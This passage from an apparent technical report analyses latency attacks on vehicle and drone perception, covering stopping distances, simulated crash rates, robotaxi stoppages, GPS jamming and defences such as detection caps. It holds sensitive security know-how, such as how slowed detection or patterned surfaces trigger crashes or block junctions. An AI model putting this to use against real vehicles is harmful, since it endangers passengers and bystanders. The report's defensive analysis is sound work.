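| Time limits and fallback | They decide whether a late result becomes a missing one, and how the vehicle responds |

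The record should also show where each timing starts and stops. In the TrackFlood tests, Gu and colleagues added detection and tracking times but left out image preparation and the decoding of the detector's output. They also locked the processor's clock at a speed that a hot or battery-powered computer may not sustain. Under the 8-level attack on YOLOv10, OC-SORT finished 99% of frames within 26 ms, leaving 7 ms before the 33 ms deadline. If the omitted steps took more than 7 ms in a vehicle, some frames that met the deadline in the test would miss it.

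Results should include the added milliseconds as well as the slowdown factor. For missed deadlines, the rise in percentage points is more useful than a ratio, which is undefined for a system that normally misses none and misses 62% under attack. The longest run of misses and the recovery time also matter, since a vehicle may cope with ten late frames spread over a minute but not with ten in a row.

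## What happens on the road when perception is late or missing?

A car with late perception keeps driving on old information, so a delay first increases its stopping distance. At 50 km/h, a delay of 100 ms adds about 1.4 m before braking starts, and a delay of 2.5 s, the average reported for SlowPerception's projector attack, adds about 35 m. The braking distance itself is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the deceleration, or about 14 m at 50 km/h with hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²).

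A much shorter delay can still affect how hard the car hits something. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car starts braking after its normal 0.2 s, it stops with about 3 m to spare. If braking starts 0.5 s later than normal, the car hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h, and if it starts 1.25 s later than normal, at the full 50 km/h.

A slow pipeline can also delay detection by more than its processing time. If the software handles one frame at a time and takes 2.5 s over each, it can't detect a pedestrian who appears just after the camera captures a frame until it has finished that frame and the next one. The worst-case delay is close to 5 s, or 69 m of travel, and the average is 3.75 s.

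### Following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, published in 2017. It gives the gap a car must keep so that it can stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time. During the response time, the car might accelerate at a rate of up to a, and it then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest the car in front could brake. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

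Response time enters three of the four terms. The car travels vρ before it reacts, may travel a further ½aρ² by accelerating, and then has to brake from the higher speed v + aρ. With both cars at 50 km/h and illustrative values of 2, 5 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B, a response time of 0.5 s requires a gap of about 17 m. Adding 100 ms raises the gap to 19 m, and adding 2.5 s instead raises it to 78 m. The 2.5 s delay adds 61 m because RSS assumes that the car might accelerate until it reacts. If the car held its speed, the delay would add 35 m.

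The rule works only if ρ is the car's true response time. A car under attack that still uses ρ = 0.5 s will keep a 17 m gap when it needs 78 m. With a response time of 3 s, a 17 m gap is safe only if both cars are moving no faster than about 4 km/h.

In SlowPerception, Ma and colleagues compare their longest delays with the three-second gap that California's handbook recommends to drivers. If both cars brake equally hard, the one behind can start braking up to 3 s after the one in front without hitting it. The delays with BoostTrack+ were all above 3 s, so they would use up the whole gap.

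### Crashes in simulation

The evidence that these delays cause crashes comes from closed-loop simulations, in which a late result changes how the car moves and therefore what its sensors detect next. For SlowTrack, Ma and colleagues connected Apollo, Baidu's driving software, to the LGSVL driving simulator and added modelled delays to the camera perception. They tested two scenarios, one in which another car changes lanes near the victim and one at a junction with stop signs, and ran each combination of attack, tracker and scenario 10 times.

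The car crashed in 95% of runs under SlowTrack and in none without an attack. The earlier attacks caused crashes in about 30% of runs on average, with 20% for Phantom Sponges and 41% for Overload. The SlowTrack paper's introduction gives its crash rate as 70%, but the detailed results work out to 95%.

The table combines the two scenarios, so each percentage covers 20 runs. The times are from a separate test on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

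| Tracker | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 0.20 s, 15% crashed | 0.41 s, 35% | 1.08 s, 95% |
| FairMOT | 0.36 s, 20% | 0.91 s, 40% | 1.73 s, 100% |
| ByteTrack | 0.19 s, 0% | 0.43 s, 40% | 0.62 s, 85% |
| BoT-SORT | 2.46 s, 45% | 3.20 s, 50% | 4.10 s, 100% |

Longer delays go with more crashes for any one tracker, but not across trackers. The table lists a delay of 2.46 s and crashes in 45% of runs for BoT-SORT, but 0.62 s and 85% for ByteTrack. This may be because the simulator didn't use the delays in the table, since Ma and colleagues describe basing their delay model on SORT alone. It would then be unclear why crash rates differ between trackers. The SORT results are probably the safest to rely on.

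The number of runs is also small. An attack that caused a crash 80% of the time would produce ten crashes in ten runs about one time in nine.

Ma and colleagues tested SlowPerception 10 times per scenario at each of 40, 48 and 56 km/h. When another car merged into the victim's lane, again with Apollo and LGSVL, the victim hit it in 28 of 30 runs. In a second simulator, CARLA, the victim drove past a stop sign in all 30 runs. The published figure of 97% combines the two scenarios, although passing a stop sign is a traffic violation and not necessarily a crash. The collision rate in the merging scenario was 93%.

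Ma and colleagues set the delay in these runs to the average for OC-SORT, the tracker that slowed down least. That works out at about 0.94 s, well below the 2.5 s average from the car-park tests. The result is more worrying because less than a second of delay was enough. At 48 km/h, the car travels 12.5 m in 0.94 s.

In the same comparison, SlowTrack had no effect in five of the six sets of runs and caused stop-sign violations in 20% of runs in the sixth, at 56 km/h, although the paper's text gives its overall score as 0%. These results are far below the earlier 95% because SlowTrack is much weaker when projected, and because the OC-SORT pipeline took only about 0.19 s per frame, in which a vehicle at 48 km/h travels about 2.5 m.

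The two studies suggest that Apollo, in these scenarios, usually copes with a delay of 0.2 s, crashes in at least a third of runs at 0.4 s, and nearly always crashes at about 1 s. These rough figures exclude the odd BoT-SORT results.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a longer delay. They attacked Pix2Seq, a detector that lists objects token by token, by making it less likely to produce the token that ends the list. Its average inference time rose from about 0.1 to 3.2 s, so the car received about 12 results in a 40-second run instead of 400. They used CARLA to simulate the cameras and SUMO, a traffic simulator, to control the other vehicles. The car hit the vehicle in front in all 40 car-following runs under attack, and had no collisions without the attack.

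This car had some protection against old data because its controller estimated the current position of the vehicle in front by assuming that vehicle had kept the same speed. But such controllers usually predict only about 2 s ahead, as Chen and colleagues point out, and the perception results were more than 3 s old.

The 100% collision rate can't be attributed to delay alone, because the attack also made the detector's output wrong. In a separate test, the car ran a red light without slowing. Chen and colleagues present this as an example and give no rate. They note that late perception can also leave a car waiting after the light has turned green, which delays the car but is much less dangerous.

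### What would a production vehicle do?

None of these simulations is described as having a fallback that detects late results and slows or stops the car. The crash rates therefore indicate how a driving system behaves without one. A commercial robotaxi would have several options, although it is hard for outsiders to know which it would use.

A car whose camera results are late could rely on its other sensors. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. If those sensors have their own processing capacity, the car can still detect a vehicle braking in front of it. But lidar and radar can't fully replace cameras, because neither can tell a red light from a green one.

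The car could also coast on its old tracks, predicting each object's position from its last known motion. If the vehicle in front brakes at 7 m/s² and the software assumes constant speed, the predicted position is wrong by 0.14 m after 0.2 s, 3.5 m after 1 s and 14 m after 2 s. The error grows with the square of the delay, so coasting can make up for a few missed frames but not a delay of several seconds. It also can't detect a person who stepped into the road after the last perception result.

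Slowing down reduces both the distance travelled during the delay and the braking distance. With 20 m of clear road ahead and braking at 7 m/s², a car that responds in 0.2 s can drive at up to 55 km/h and still stop in time. With a response time of 1 s, the limit is 40 km/h, and with 2.5 s it is 24 km/h. A slower car may therefore be able to continue safely through a moderate attack, as long as it measures the delay correctly, but it has to stop if it loses perception completely.

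### The minimal risk condition

A fallback aims to bring the vehicle to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach it without human help.

The definition does not specify where the vehicle stops. A parking space is usually safer than the hard shoulder, and the shoulder is safer than the middle lane, but reaching the safer places requires more perception. To pull over from the middle lane, a car has to find a gap in the next lane and a free space at the side of the road. A car with no current perception can do little more than brake along the path it had already planned. An attack on perception can therefore prevent the car from reaching the safest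 places to stop.

A stop in a live lane is a hazard because other drivers don't expect it. A driver approaching at 80 km/h, who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s², needs about 69 m to stop. On a bend or behind a lorry, the driver may not see the stationary car from that far. Braking gently gives traffic behind more warning but keeps the car moving without perception for longer. From 50 km/h, a stop at 2 m/s² takes 7 s and 48 m, compared with 2 s and 14 m at 7 m/s².

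The danger continues after the car has stopped. Passengers may have to choose between staying in a car that another vehicle could hit and walking across moving traffic. The car may also block an ambulance or fire engine.

### Robotaxis that stopped on public roads

Robotaxis have stopped unexpectedly on real streets many times, and these incidents provide much better evidence about the effects of stopping than simulations provide about crashes. Of the four events below, only the first was a deliberate attack.

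| Event | What stopped the cars | Attack or failure | Role of perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, summer 2023 | Protesters put traffic cones on the bonnets | Attack | Probably worked, and triggered the stop |
| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | A power cut and too many requests to remote staff | Failure | No sign that it was late |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | A "system malfunction", according to police | Failure, on the evidence so far | Unknown |
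| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Crowds, road closures and heavy traffic | Failure | No sign that it was late |

In July 2023, a campaign group called Safe Street Rebel placed cones on Cruise and Waymo robotaxis to protest against their expansion in San Francisco. A car with a cone on its bonnet stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The protesters needed no equipment beyond the cones and no knowledge of the software. They probably didn't need perception to fail, since the cone really was on the car. Current vehicles may respond differently, but the protest is the clearest example of strangers taking a robotaxi out of service by making it stop as a precaution.

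The December 2025 power cut began with a fire at a substation and affected about 130,000 homes and businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped in the middle of junctions and other cars had to swerve around them. The Waymos' software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone stops and takes turns, but it sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Its explanation centred on a backlog of confirmation requests, according to the local news site Hoodline (2025). The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire.

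GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a later investigation by Fast Company magazine, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day. Workers had to move about 60 cars by hand. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with the company. These numbers don't necessarily contradict Waymo's, because a fleet can handle thousands of junctions correctly and still get stuck many times.

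Remote help is a shared resource, so a fallback that works for one car can fail when many cars need it at once. GSMinfo quotes Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, as saying that each blockage caused by a stopped car takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve. If a false obstacle at one junction stopped a robotaxi every four minutes, and each took 20 minutes to clear, about five would be stuck there at any time. An attacker could therefore keep the junction blocked by causing only a brief perception fault in each car.

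More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. One pressed the emergency button after the promised staff failed to arrive within five minutes, and eventually left the car without help. Others stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

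Police reported no injuries. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, mentions reports of rear-end collisions and of emergency call functions that didn't work properly in some cars. If the reports are right, the stop caused the kind of crash that makes stopping in a live lane a poor fallback.

The cause is less certain. Police said only that the system had malfunctioned, and were still investigating the next day. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. The commentary gives no source for this. If it is correct, the cars may still have been able to perceive the road but stopped instead of driving to a safer place.

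San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after the Wuhan stoppage and resumed them in July. 凤凰网 describes a mandatory national standard, still in draft in June 2026, that would require a car's onboard system to handle poor communications or failed remote assistance.

The July 2026 event in San Francisco was smaller. About a dozen Waymos got stuck after a fireworks display, some for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Better perception would probably not have helped, because the cars had nowhere to go. But a stopped robotaxi can become harder to recover the longer it waits, because its battery can run out.

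The Wuhan failure is the most relevant of these to an attacker who wants to stop a whole fleet. Such an attacker would probably achieve far more by attacking a service that every car depends on than by attacking perception. A fault in that service can stop all the cars within minutes, while a pattern on a wall affects only the cars that pass it.

### Emergency braking after half a second

An attacker may need very little time to make a car stop. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., September 2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views from two lenses. In a real-world driving test, an attack lasting 0.5 s triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. Tests in the CARLA simulator showed that the attack can work at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

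A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one appears in almost the same position. The software matches each part of one image to the other and calculates the distance as

Z = fB/s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses, and s is the shift between the two images. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, an object 20 m away has a shift of 4.2 pixels. If the software measures 10.5 pixels instead, it places the object 8 m away.

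Repeating patterns, such as evenly spaced stripes, make this kind of error more likely because several shifts give almost equally good matches. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that simple patterns could control the estimated distance of real obstacles, without the optimisation that most attacks on neural networks require. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. Deep-learning depth models had a similar weakness.

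This is a deception attack that reduces availability only through the braking it triggers. Sudden braking can also cause a crash. A human driver who follows one second behind at 40 km/h, takes 1.5 s to react and brakes equally hard needs about 5.6 m more than the gap provides.

The vehicle could wait for more evidence before braking, but this would delay braking just as a latency attack does. Requiring a threat to persist for another half second would make this attack harder, but it would also add 7 m to the stopping distance at 50 km/h whenever the obstacle is real.

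## What happens in the air when perception is late or missing?

A drone with late perception may hit something before it can respond, as a car may, but the drone can't pull over and switch off. Most small drones are multirotors, which stay level only because a control loop keeps adjusting the speed of each of their propellers. This loop runs up to 1,000 times a second, according to *Roofline Model for UAVs* (Krishnan, Wan and colleagues, 2022), and usually has its own small processor, the flight controller. So a detector running two seconds late doesn't make the drone fall unless detection and flight control share a computer.

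Weight also limits how much backup hardware a drone can carry. A car can take a second computer and a few more cameras with hardly any effect on how it drives. When Krishnan and colleagues added 50 g to a small test drone, its predicted safe speed dropped from 2.13 to 1.58 m/s. If everything fails, a car usually comes to rest on the road, while a drone may come down on bystanders.

### Losing obstacles, position or balance

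A drone that loses only its obstacle detection can still determine its position and hold it. It must stop before it reaches the next obstacle. After that, the main danger is that something else flies into it.

Losing position is more urgent. The drone can stay level and hold its height with an air-pressure sensor, but it can't detect that it is drifting with the wind. A 5 m/s wind can move it up to 300 m in a minute. Jamming satellite navigation can cause this, as can slow perception if the drone locates itself by camera. In a simulated test, *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) added pauses to a visual localisation program while a drone flew in a circle with a radius of 25 m. To fail no more than 20% of the time, the drone could fly at 5 m/s when the program processed 8 frames a second, but at only 1 m/s when it processed 1 frame a second. The pauses were meant to imitate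 slower computers, but a latency attack would have much the same effect.

Without control of its attitude, meaning its tilt and heading, a multirotor can tip over almost at once. Without air resistance, it would then fall 10 m in 1.4 s and 100 m in 4.5 s. If it was flying at 10 m/s when it failed at 100 m, it could land 45 m further on, so people who aren't directly below are also at risk.

Sound can disturb the gyroscope, as described earlier, but an attacker can also keep sensor readings from reaching the software that estimates attitude on time. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) describes an attack that changes the motion sensor's settings. The software depends on how often the sensor delivers readings, so its attitude estimates arrive severely late. The attack worked on commercial flight controllers and could push a drone more than 30 m off its planned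 path. It also evaded or delayed detection by monitoring software and didn't require the attacker to keep feeding in false readings.

### How fast can a drone fly and still stop?

Suppose a drone can detect obstacles up to a distance d ahead, takes a time t to respond, and then brakes at a rate a. At speed v, it travels vt before it starts braking and v²/2a while braking. The fastest safe speed is the one at which these distances add up to exactly d:

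vt + v²/2a = d

Solving for v gives

v = a(−t + √(t² + 2d/a))

The table uses a sensing range of 10 m. Braking at 10 m/s² while holding height takes a tilt of about 45°. The lower deceleration, 2.3 m/s², is the calculated value in *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* for a drone carrying a heavy desktop-class computer.

| Response time | Safe speed, braking at 10 m/s² | Safe speed, braking at 2.3 m/s² |
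|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 13.7 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| 500 ms | 10.0 m/s | 5.7 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 3.7 m/s | 3.1 m/s |

A delay lowers the agile drone's maximum safe speed far more than the sluggish drone's, which was already limited by its weak braking. At a response time of 2.5 s, the two speeds are similar because both drones cover most of the 10 m while waiting for a result.

A drone can slow to the lower, safe speed only if it detects that its perception is late. If it keeps flying at 13.7 m/s when its response time has risen to 500 ms, it travels almost 7 m before braking and hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. With a response time of 2.5 s, it hits the obstacle at full speed.

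Krishnan and colleagues checked the formula with four custom-built drones that had to stop within 3 m. The predicted safe speeds were too high, with errors of 5.1 to 9.5%. One drone overshot in two of its five trials at 2 m/s and stopped reliably only when slowed to 1.9 m/s. The formula leaves out effects such as payloads that shift during hard braking, so designers should treat the speed it predicts as an upper limit.

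As with a car, the worst-case response time is twice the processing time if the software handles one frame at a time. At 2.5 s per frame, the safe speed is then about 2 m/s. Some systems take even longer to respond because they require confirmation. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) describes a planner that adds an obstacle to its map only after two or three observations. Three frames normally take a fraction of a second, but at 2.5 s each they take 7.5 s.

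A longer sensing range can make up for a long delay. With a range of 40 m instead of 10 m, the agile drone could fly at 12.7 m/s even with a response time of 2.5 s. Systems for avoiding other aircraft have longer sensing ranges. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) calculates that its cameras can reliably detect a six-rotor drone at 287 m, which leaves 14.35 s in a head-on approach. A delay of 2.5 s would use about a sixth of that time.

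### Dodging instead of stopping

A drone can also avoid an obstacle by moving sideways. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, studied a robot that wants to reach its destination as quickly as possible and so never slows down. It has to get out of the way before it arrives at the obstacle. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, give the resulting speed limit as

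v = d/(t + 2√(s/a))

where s is how far the drone must move sideways. It accelerates over the first half of that distance and brakes over the second, and each half takes √(s/a).

If a drone has to move 0.8 m sideways to dodge an obstacle, can accelerate at 10 m/s² and detects obstacles at 10 m, its maximum safe speed is 16.2 m/s with a response time of 50 ms, 9.4 m/s with 500 ms and 3.3 m/s with 2.5 s. Dodging allows a higher speed than stopping when perception is fast, but a slightly lower one once the response time exceeds about 0.3 s. Dodging also requires free space beside the obstacle. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* points out that a real drone has to tilt before it can move sideways, which takes more time.

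Latency can seem to matter little in research on this formula. For a sensing range of 2 m, Mandaokar and Rinner calculate a speed limit of 3.38 m/s with an ordinary camera (26 ms latency) and 3.49 m/s with an event camera (7 ms). According to Drone Below's *Event Cameras Help Autonomous Drones Duck and Dive* (2019), the event camera would raise the limit by about 12% on a drone whose thrust was 20 times its weight, but the most powerful drones then had a ratio of only about 10.

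Mandaokar and Rinner built a radar system that took 75 ms from first detecting an object to commanding a dodge. Their drone avoided a thrown ball in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 untethered outdoor attempts. They conclude that sensing latency was not the limiting factor, since the dodge itself took about 330 ms.

These results compare delays of a few milliseconds with delays of a few tens of milliseconds, so they don't show that a drone can tolerate the longer delays some attacks cause. With a 2 m range and a response time of 2.5 s, the same formula gives a maximum speed of only 0.65 m/s, which is slower than walking pace.

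Slowing down doesn't help much if the obstacle is moving too. In Mandaokar and Rinner's extension of the analysis to this case, a hovering drone with a response time of 2.5 s needs about 15 m of warning to dodge an object coming straight at it at 5 m/s. If the drone can see only 10 m, no flying speed is safe.

### Fixed-wing aircraft

A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up, so it can't slow to 3.7 m/s when perception is late. It has to turn away instead. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 15 m/s and a 45° bank, the radius is about 23 m. If the drone detects a wall 50 m ahead, it can fly another 27 m before it has to start turning, which allows a delay of 1.8 s. Any longer delay leads to a collision if 15 m/s is already close to the drone's minimum speed.

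Fixed-wing aircraft cope better with other failures. Many are stable enough to fly level for a while without constant correction, and they can glide if the motor stops. A glide may give the aircraft time to recover, but it also makes the landing place harder to predict. Without current perception, the aircraft still can't tell whether the field ahead is empty.

### Which fallbacks need the sensor under attack?

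A multirotor in trouble can usually hover, climb, fly back to its starting point or land. None of these works if it loses attitude control. The table shows how the other two losses affect each option.

| Fallback | What it needs | If obstacle detection fails | If position fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Position | Works until something flies into the drone | The drone drifts with the wind |
| Climb | Height and clear space above | Works in the open, but not under trees or a bridge | The drone still drifts, and the jamming may get worse |
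| Return | Position and a clear route | Safe only along a route already known to be clear | Fails, or takes the drone to the wrong place |
| Land | Height and a clear place below | The drone may land on a person or a car | The drone drifts on the way down |

Many drones use a camera instead of satellite navigation to hold their position indoors, and obstacle detection may depend on the same camera. An attack that overloads the computer could then disable obstacle detection and hovering at once, leaving the drone without what seems the safest response when obstacle detection fails.

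Climbing can bring a drone out from behind a building and into a distant jammer's line of sight. A Lithuanian drone operator quoted in diena.lt's *Kaliningrado GPS slopinimas kelia chaosą* said his drone could receive all 31 satellites at 60 m but that the number would fall above 80 m.

A descent from 100 m at 2 m/s takes 50 s, during which a 5 m/s wind could carry a drone that doesn't know its position up to 250 m. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) treats landing as a separate perception problem because the safe speed falls as computing latency rises. A slow descent removes much of that problem, since even with a response time of 2.5 s, a drone descending at 2 m/s needs little more than 5 m to stop. But descending slowly doesn't help if the camera is blinded, because it then can't show a person standing below, however long the descent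 takes.

### Drones lost to navigation interference

In the summer of 2025, pilots lost dozens of drones on the Lithuanian coast as Russia stepped up satellite navigation interference from Kaliningrad, tv3.lt's *Rusai ruošiasi „Zapad“ ir blokuoja GPS* reports. Some fell, while others flew on until their batteries ran out. A Klaipėda University drone worth €10,000 crashed into the dunes. An experienced pilot told the broadcaster that a drone that loses satellite navigation becomes unstable and drifts downwind rather than dropping immediately. A skilled pilot can still land it, the pilot said, but an autonomous drone has no pilot to take over.

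Lifeguards in the resort of Palanga had saved 15 people with the help of a drone the previous summer. The drone was undamaged, but they stopped flying it because they feared the interference would make it fall on someone.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Lithuania's communications regulator told diena.lt that it recorded about 350 disruptions to aircraft navigation and 600 misleading signals a week. Those figures don't show the risk for a single flight, because they don't count lost drones and nobody has reported how many drones flew in the same area without trouble.

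In RMF24's *"Uciekające" drony na wybrzeżu*, a professional operator on the Polish coast said that her drone flew off in an unknown direction instead of returning to its starting point, and then crashed. The Polish air navigation agency warned pilots that their drones were highly likely to fly away or fall.

False position signals can defeat a return fallback more thoroughly than jamming, because the drone has no indication that its position is wrong. On 4 October 2025, three Georgian news outlets lost control of drones filming a protest in Tbilisi, according to *“დაბრმავებული” დრონები*, an article by Radio Tavisupleba, Radio Liberty's Georgian service. That evening, phones in the city centre showed their owners near the airport, some 20 km away. One drone landed on a roof in the centre while its navigation system also placed it near the airport. The journalists suspect that the authorities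 interfered deliberately, but this is unconfirmed. Radio Liberty's drone was flying low, and its operator brought it back.

The most serious recent case involved a crewed aircraft. In May 2026, an air ambulance crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise had knocked out its satellite navigation. WBUR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) calls it the first civilian crash in the US linked to military jamming. Investigators had not yet determined the cause, according to Fox News' *NTSB report ties fatal air ambulance crash to GPS jamming exercise*.

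### Can an attack drain the battery?

*AutoPilot* (2021), a method for designing drone computers, calculates the energy a flight needs by multiplying the total power of the rotors, computer and other electronics by the flight time. An attack could therefore drain the battery by making the computer draw more power or keeping the drone in the air longer.

Making the onboard computer work harder shortens most drones' flights only slightly. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* describes a drone that uses about 520 W in total, of which its computer, a Jetson TX2, uses at most 15 W. If an attack drove that computer from no power to its full 15 W, the total would rise from 505 to 520 W, and a 20-minute flight would become about 35 seconds shorter. This is the largest effect that an attack on the computer's workload could have, because the computer can't draw more than 15 W. More powerful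 computers use a larger share of a drone's total power, up to 24% for a desktop-class processor that few drones would carry.

Keeping the drone in the air longer uses far more energy than running its computer at full power. Most of the rotors' power goes into holding the drone up, so flying slower saves little power. At 10 m/s, a 3 km delivery takes 5 minutes and uses about 43 Wh. If late perception forces the drone to slow to 3.7 m/s, the same trip takes more than 13 minutes and uses about 117 Wh. The extra 74 Wh is about 60 times what the computer would use at full power during the original trip.

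In the localisation test with added pauses, cutting the processing rate from 8 frames a second to 1 also raised the energy needed for the flight, from 21.1 to 76.9 kJ.

Hovering until perception recovers also drains the battery. At 520 W, each minute uses almost 9 Wh, or a twentieth of the battery in the 20-minute example. A stopped robotaxi can wait for hours, but this drone would have to land within minutes, even if its perception had not recovered.

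A backup computer adds to the problem because of its weight. A Jetson Xavier with its heat sink weighs 380 g, according to the same study. Judging by the study's figures for drones of different weights, carrying a second one would take roughly 60 W of extra rotor power, about twice what the computer itself consumes.

### No latency attack tested in flight

Nobody appears to have published a test of a latency attack on the perception of a flying drone. The evidence comes from cars, desktop computers and small computer boards on a bench. The closest flight test is the ContainerDrone crash, but that drone didn't use its own perception to determine its position.

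There is good reason to think the attacks would also work on drones. *Project SCOUT* (2026) describes an interceptor drone that runs YOLO26n on board to detect other drones and ByteTrack to follow them. In the TrackFlood tests, the attack slowed YOLO26 and ByteTrack about threefold on a Jetson board. Drones also tend to carry smaller computers than cars do, and the camera attacks usually caused longer delays on smaller computers.

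But a large slowdown doesn't necessarily change how fast a drone can fly. The next table applies the stopping formula to published processing times, assuming a 10 m range and braking at 10 m/s². It counts each frame's processing time once and includes no other delays, so the real speeds would be lower.

| Attack and computer | Processing time, normal and attacked | Safe speed, normal and attacked |
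|---|---|---|
| Overload, Jetson NX | 16 ms, 218 ms | 14.0 m/s, 12.1 m/s |
| SlowTrack, Jetson AGX Orin | 39 ms, 176 ms | 13.8 m/s, 12.5 m/s |
| DetStorm, Jetson Nano | 0.13 s, 7.17 s | 12.9 m/s, 1.4 m/s |

Overload made the Jetson NX 13 times slower but would lower the drone's maximum safe speed by only about 2 m/s. A drone that normally flies a few metres a second below that limit could keep its usual speed. Under DetStorm, the same drone would have to slow almost to a halt to avoid hitting the obstacle.

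DetStorm is also the hardest of the three to apply to drones, because it needs large surfaces close to the camera. A delivery drone flying at 60 m has no wall nearby, and anything on the ground changes in apparent size and angle as the drone moves. A drone flying slowly between warehouse shelves operates in conditions much closer to what DetStorm needs, so a warehouse would be a sensible place to run the first flight test.

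## Which defences limit the harm, and what do they cost?

A defence can guarantee that a stage finishes on time only if it limits how much work reaches that stage. Cleaning the image or hardening the detector can make a slowdown less likely, but neither limits the work, so an attacker who gets past them can still cause a long delay. However, software that limits its work by discarding some of its input may discard the boxes around real pedestrians during an attack.

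### Limiting what enters NMS

An admission cap limits the number of boxes that enter NMS, while an emission cap limits the number that leave it. If 20,000 candidates pass the confidence filter, NMS with an emission cap of 300 makes up to 200 million comparisons before shortening its list to 300. An admission cap of 2,000 keeps only the 2,000 most confident candidates, so NMS makes at most 2 million comparisons.

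The vehicle's hardware determines how high the admission cap can be. *Can't Slow me Down* expresses the time budget in a form that simplifies to

aC² + bC < D − N

where C is the number of candidates, D is the deadline and N is the time the neural network takes. The constant a depends on how fast the computer calculates overlaps, and b on how fast it copies data between processors. The largest C that fits is

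C = (−b + √(b² + 4a(D − N)))/2a

The solution printed in the paper has a sign error, which would allow fewer boxes when more time was available.

In the Overload tests on a Jetson NX, 24,000 candidates added about 200 ms. If copying time is ignored, about 7,000 candidates would fit within a 33 ms deadline. Ordinary images in those tests produced at most 234 candidates, so a cap of 7,000 would not have rejected any of their candidates.

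If detections are capped, phantoms can displace real objects during an attack. *Phantom Sponges* and Groundswell create phantoms that score only just above the confidence threshold, so clearly visible objects would probably be kept. A distant pedestrian with a low score might be dropped, and an attacker who knew about the cap could try to create higher-scoring phantoms.

*Latency NMS Attacks* reports that all three defences it tested with the EVADE framework succeeded. One was an emission cap, which limits the number of boxes leaving NMS to 10. EVADE measures success mainly by that number, so the cap was bound to pass, even though it doesn't reduce the computation NMS performs.

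A cap of 10 objects is also far too low for a busy road. In the denser driving scenes of the TrackFlood tests, RT-DETR reported an average of 22.8 objects per frame without an attack, so the cap would discard more than half of them. The software would first drop the detections with the lowest confidence scores, which tend to be small, distant or partly hidden objects, such as a child between parked cars.

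### Limiting what reaches the tracker

Detectors without NMS need a cap on the number of detections they pass to the tracker. Gu and colleagues tested two kinds of cap against TrackFlood. One keeps only the most confident detections in the whole frame, and the other divides the image into a grid and keeps at most three detections per cell. The table gives the results with ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, where the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

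| Detector | Cap | Normal detections kept | Time under attack compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 40 per frame | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR | 20 per frame | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 per frame | 42% | 1.01× |
| RT-DETR | 3 per cell | 33% | 1.04× |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 15 per frame | 100% | 1.16× |
| YOLO26 | 10 per frame | 95% | 1.10× |
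| YOLO26 | 5 per frame | 67% | 1.03× |
| YOLO26 | 3 per cell | 88% | 1.09× |

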